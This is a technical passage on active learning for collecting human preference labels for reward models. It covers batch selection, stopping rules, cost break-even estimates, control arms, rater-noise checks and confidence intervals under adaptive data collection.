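Sending out the 2,000 highest-scoring pairs at once would risk the same repetition as in BALD's batches of Reddit summaries. With D-optimality, the developer can avoid this by choosing one pair at a time and updating the information matrix after each choice. The update uses only the pair's features and its currently estimated gap, so it needs no label. Suppose the best pair has a label weight $w$ of 0.25 and a predictive variance $v$ of 4, so its score $w\,v$ is 1. After it is added to the batch, the variance of an identical pair falls to $v/(1+w\,v) = 2$ and its score to 0.5. The developer would then choose a different pair with a score of 0.6 over the identical one.

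*Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) describes BatchBALD, which scores the information gain of the batch as a whole and builds the batch greedily. Methods that need less computation add randomness or a diversity bonus to the individual scores. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026), a paper on control systems, combines uncertainty with diversity in this way. The developer has to set the strength of the bonus, but the right value varies between datasets, and a developer who collects data only once has no chance to tune it.

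### When to stop

*From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning, lists the usual rules for when to stop: the gain on a validation set falls below a threshold, the predictions stabilize, or the money runs out. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) points out that a rule based on performance requires extra labels to measure it. In the example, the 2,000 test labels are also used to decide when to stop.

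Bıyık and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop asking questions. It subtracts the cost of each possible question from its expected information gain, and stops when the result is negative for every question. The rule only needs to look one question ahead. A question's expected information gain can only shrink as other questions are answered, so if no question is worth its cost now, no sequence of questions is either.

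To use this rule, a developer has to decide how much a bit of information is worth. At $50 per bit, a $2 label must provide at least 0.04 bits. Bıyık and colleagues set this minimum by simulating 100 users and noting when learning levelled off, then tested it on 100 others. The rule also relies on the reward model's estimate of its uncertainty, so collection will stop too early if the model is overconfident.

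For a large reward model, judging whole batches is simpler. In the example, a batch of 2,600 labels costs $5,200. The developer could stop after two batches in a row each produce an improvement in the test result worth less than $5,200. Requiring two reduces the risk of stopping because of one unlucky result.

### What selection has to save

Suppose random selection needs $N$ labels at a price $c$, and a selection rule saves a share $s$ of them. The rule adds a computing cost $C$, a cost of delay $D$, and $R$ repeat labels that serve only to measure noise. Then

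$$\text{net gain} = sNc - (C + D + Rc), \qquad s_{\text{break-even}} = \frac{C + D + Rc}{Nc}.$$

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the developer needs 14,000 labels instead of 20,000. These are the pilot's 2,000 and 12,000 selected ones. This saves 30% of the labeling cost, or $12,000. Scoring the pool costs $1,000, and the 600 repeats cost $1,200. Waiting for the model between batches adds eight working days at $400 a day, or $3,200. The net saving is $6,600. The pilot's other labels add no cost because they also train the reward model.

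The break-even saving is 13.5%, well below the savings of about a third in the better tests on reward models. The break-even saving depends heavily on the price of a label.

| Price per label | Cost of 20,000 random labels | Extra costs of selection | Break-even saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $4,000 | $4,320 | None is enough |
| $2 | $40,000 | $5,400 | 13.5% |
| $20 | $400,000 | $16,200 | 4% |

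These figures assume that a selected label costs the same as a random one. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* warns that selection rules often pick ambiguous cases, which take people longer to label, and that tests on already labeled data largely ignore the extra time. If the selected pairs take a fifth longer and the developer pays by the hour, the 12,000 selected labels cost $2.40 each, and the net gain falls from $6,600 to $1,800.

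### Estimating the saving with a control arm

After five batches, the developer has 3,000 control labels and 10,000 selected ones. To estimate how many labels selection saves, the developer fits one reward model to the pilot and control labels, and others to the pilot labels plus increasing numbers of selected labels (the first 500, 1,000, 1,500 and so on). If 2,000 selected labels give the same test result as 3,000 control labels, selection has reduced the number of labels needed after the pilot by a third. For a clean comparison, the model that chooses pairs should be trained only on the pilot and selected labels. The final reward model can be trained on all the labels.

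*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) measures savings this way, using learning curves from a simulated person and robot. Random questions reached an error of 10% after 958 answers. Information gain took 563 answers (41% fewer), and a rule called boundary lookahead took 413 (57% fewer). At two minutes per question, boundary lookahead would have saved 18 hours of a person's time compared with random questions.

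The control labels also help train the final model, so the control arm's net cost is less than the price of its labels. If selection reduces the number of labels needed by a third, 3,000 random labels are as useful for training as 2,000 selected ones. The arm therefore requires 1,000 extra labels, which cost $2,000 and reduce the net gain to $4,600.

Comparing the two reward models once gives a very uncertain estimate of the saving. Suppose they disagree on 10% of the 2,000 test pairs. The difference between their accuracies then has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. If accuracy rises by half a point per 1,000 labels, that error corresponds to about 1,400 labels, more than the 1,000-label saving the developer is trying to detect.

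Log-likelihood is more sensitive than accuracy, which changes only when a prediction crosses 50%. Du and colleagues compared their design with random selection on 15 repeated splits of the data. Accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.17, so the gain could easily be chance. Log-likelihood rose by 0.0028, with an interval from 0.0024 to 0.0032. Paired intervals like these are a good way to report a comparison with a control arm.

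Results also vary between runs. In one comparison in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Llama-3.2-3B's win rate averaged 86.3% with random selection and 87.5% with the margin rule over three runs. The standard deviations were 12.4 and 6.7 points, so a 95% interval for the 1.2-point difference extends more than 20 points either way.

The table shows how the uncertainty in an average saving of 33% depends on the number of runs, assuming single runs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (another invented figure). Selection breaks even if it saves 2,700 of the 18,000 labels remaining after the pilot, or 15%.

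| Runs | 95% interval for the saving | Clearly above break-even? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −17% to 83% | No |
| 5 | 8% to 58% | No |
| 10 | 19% to 47% | Yes |

Retraining on the same labels with a new random seed doesn't count as a new run, because it leaves out the chance variation in which pairs are collected and how raters answer. A better method is to divide the prompts into ten groups, each with its own selected and control arms. Each control arm would then have only 300 labels, so the estimate would apply to the early part of the learning curve, where the saving may be different.

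### Signs that selection is going wrong

A rule that selects pairs with unpredictable answers can drift towards pairs that people cannot tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast its owner would like it to reach for a plate. It asks the owner to compare 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, because a correct answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but nobody can see the difference. When this happens in a collection, repeat agreement falls towards 50% on selected pairs and holds steady on random ones.

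Some fall in repeat agreement is normal. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that exact preferences can be recovered only from decisions that include very close ones. The developer should therefore compare repeat agreement with the rate implied by the reward model. If the model gives one output in each pair a 75% chance of being preferred, raters should repeat their choice 62.5% of the time. If they repeat it only 51% of the time, they probably can't see the predicted difference.

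One remedy is to replace entropy with information gain, and another is to let raters answer "about equal". With the setting Bıyık and colleagues used in their simulations, a rater gives this answer 46% of the time when the two options are tied and 10% of the time when the gap between them is 3, so the answer is evidence that the gap is small.

If the assumed rater noise is wrong, predicted and observed agreement will differ. For example, a developer might fit the model to careful raters in the pilot and then hire less reliable ones. The table shows how often the new raters would pick the output that the model scores higher.

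| Model's prediction | New raters half as consistent (β = 0.5) | New raters reverse 10% of answers (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 62% | 68% |
| 95% | 81% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% |

As the pairs get clearer, agreement keeps rising towards 100% if the problem is low consistency, but levels off at 90% if it is careless reversals. The remedy is to refit β or ε before selecting the next batch. The control pairs are better for this check than the selected ones, because selection rules tend to pick pairs that the model has misjudged.

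Redundant batches are easy to detect. *Diversity-Aware Batch-Mode Active Learning for Efficient Sampling in Data-Driven Constitutive Modeling* (2026), a paper on simulating materials, calculates the cosine similarity between each pair of selected experiments and counts the near-duplicates. A developer can do the same for preference comparisons, using their feature differences and ignoring the sign of the similarity, since swapping the two outputs in a comparison reverses the sign. Many values near 1, or a few prompts that keep reappearing, mean the batch needs a stronger penalty for similarity.

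Features become outdated when training updates the whole network. To check how much this affects selection, the developer can score the pool again after a refit and count how many pairs from the last batch the rule would still have chosen. If only a few remain, the batches are too large or the information matrix still contains old features. Liu and colleagues note that many designs rely on local approximations, and that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

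Frozen features may have the opposite problem of being too simple. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, a linear reward model stopped improving before it reached the 10% error target, while a Gaussian process kept learning from questions chosen by the same rule. When the selected and control arms both level off early, a more flexible model will probably help more than additional labels.

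The selected data may also stop resembling the prompts in use. If medical questions are 5% of real traffic but 25% of the selected labels, a reward model that cannot fit every topic well will fit medical questions at the expense of the rest. When this happens, the model improves on selected pairs but not on a fresh random sample of current prompts. Quotas by topic prevent the mismatch. Reweighting can correct it afterwards, with a weight of 0.2 for medical labels and 1.27 for the others, but this reduces the effective sample size to about 82% of the number of labels.

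Liu and colleagues point out that tuning can also lead a language model to write outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, and the reward model may be unreliable on those outputs. The developer should therefore generate new outputs from the tuned model and add them to the pool for the next batch.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals can fail

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that earlier answers did not affect which data were collected later. Suppose two outputs are exactly tied, and a second rater compares them only if the first prefers A. Half the time, the only label favours B and the estimated share for A is 0. Otherwise the estimate is 1 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average estimate is therefore 0.375 instead of 0.5, even though every rater is unbiased.

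Stopping early also causes errors. If a developer checks the results for a tied pair up to five times at equal intervals, and stops as soon as an ordinary 95% confidence interval excludes a tie, the chance of wrongly declaring a winner is 14% instead of 5%. With up to 20 checks, it is 25%.

The same problem affects a reward model with many weights. Let $e_s$ be the difference between label $s$ and its expected value, $M$ the information matrix, and $z_s$ the feature difference of the pair. The error in the estimated gap of a pair with feature difference $z$ is approximately

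$$\sum_s \big(z^\top M^{-1} z_s\big)\, e_s.$$

If the developer chose all the pairs in advance, the terms in brackets are constants and the errors average out at a known rate. If earlier answers influenced later choices, $M$ depends on the errors, and the errors may no longer average out in the same way.

*Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits* (Jun, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves a confidence bound for pairs chosen in advance, and Zhao and Jun use this bound. Earlier bounds that allow adaptive choice are wider because they include a term that grows with the square root of the number of features. For 4,096 features, 10,000 labels and 95% confidence, they are about 18 times as wide, ignoring other constants.

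Zhao and Jun's second method keeps the narrower bound by separating the labels used to choose pairs from those used to estimate the weights. In each round, it calculates a design from the previous round's estimate, collects labels, and fits a new estimate to those labels alone. It then drops the pairs whose order is clear and repeats the process until none remain. No single round produces a reward model that is reliable for every pair, so the method combines the lists of pairs from all rounds, including repeats. It collects a new label for each entry and fits the final reward model to the new labels only. Because the new labels had no influence on the list, the bound holds as long as raters don't just repeat answers they remember.

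This doubles the labels in the main rounds, so the method saves labels only if those rounds would otherwise need less than half as many as random selection. The guarantee also requires a warm-up sample, which Zhao and Jun's formula puts at over half a million labels even for a reward model with five features and a pool of 100 pairs. The bound assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, and a fresh sample does not protect against careless reversals or missing features.

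Other methods avoid the second sample. *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (Lee, Yun and Jun, 2024) builds a confidence set from all the weights that fit the labels nearly as well as the best ones. The set stays valid when earlier answers influence later choices. *Post-ADC Inference* (2026) corrects p-values and intervals after adaptive collection, including when the analyst uses the same data to decide what to compare. But *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (2025) points out that many corrections fail if the assumed model is wrong. Liu and colleagues describe valid inference for RLHF under such complications as largely open.

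Most developers need to know how accurate the finished reward model is, not a bound on every reward gap. They can measure that accuracy on a random test set, whatever method chose the training pairs. With 2,000 test labels on separate prompts and a measured accuracy of 70%, an ordinary 95% interval runs from 68% to 72%. The interval remains valid as long as the developer has not used those labels to choose pairs or decide when to stop collecting. A developer who has used them to decide when to stop needs a new labeled test set for the final figure.

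### Which rule to use

The choice of selection method depends on the number of features as well as on the goal and the raters. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, choosing questions by information gain took fewer questions than choosing them at random when there were few features, but more at the highest number of features tested.

| Rule | Use it when | Avoid it when |
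|---|---|---|
| Predictive variance | Answers are about equally noisy for every candidate, as with numerical ratings or a pool of near-ties | The pool contains many clear-cut pairs |
| Information gain | The posterior is reliable, and the developer can update it often or score whole batches | Predicted and observed agreement diverge, or there are many features and the control arm shows no benefit |
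| D-optimality | Features are stable or easy to recompute, batches are large, and the sizes of the gaps matter | Only the order matters, or raters make careless reversals at an unknown rate |
| Joint selection of pairs and raters | Raters share the same tastes but differ clearly in consistency or price, and repeats have measured the difference | A low β may reflect unusual tastes, or each rater has few labels |
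| Random selection | Labels are cheap, the budget covers most of the pool, or the likely saving is below break-even | Labels are expensive and a control arm has shown a clear saving on a similar task |
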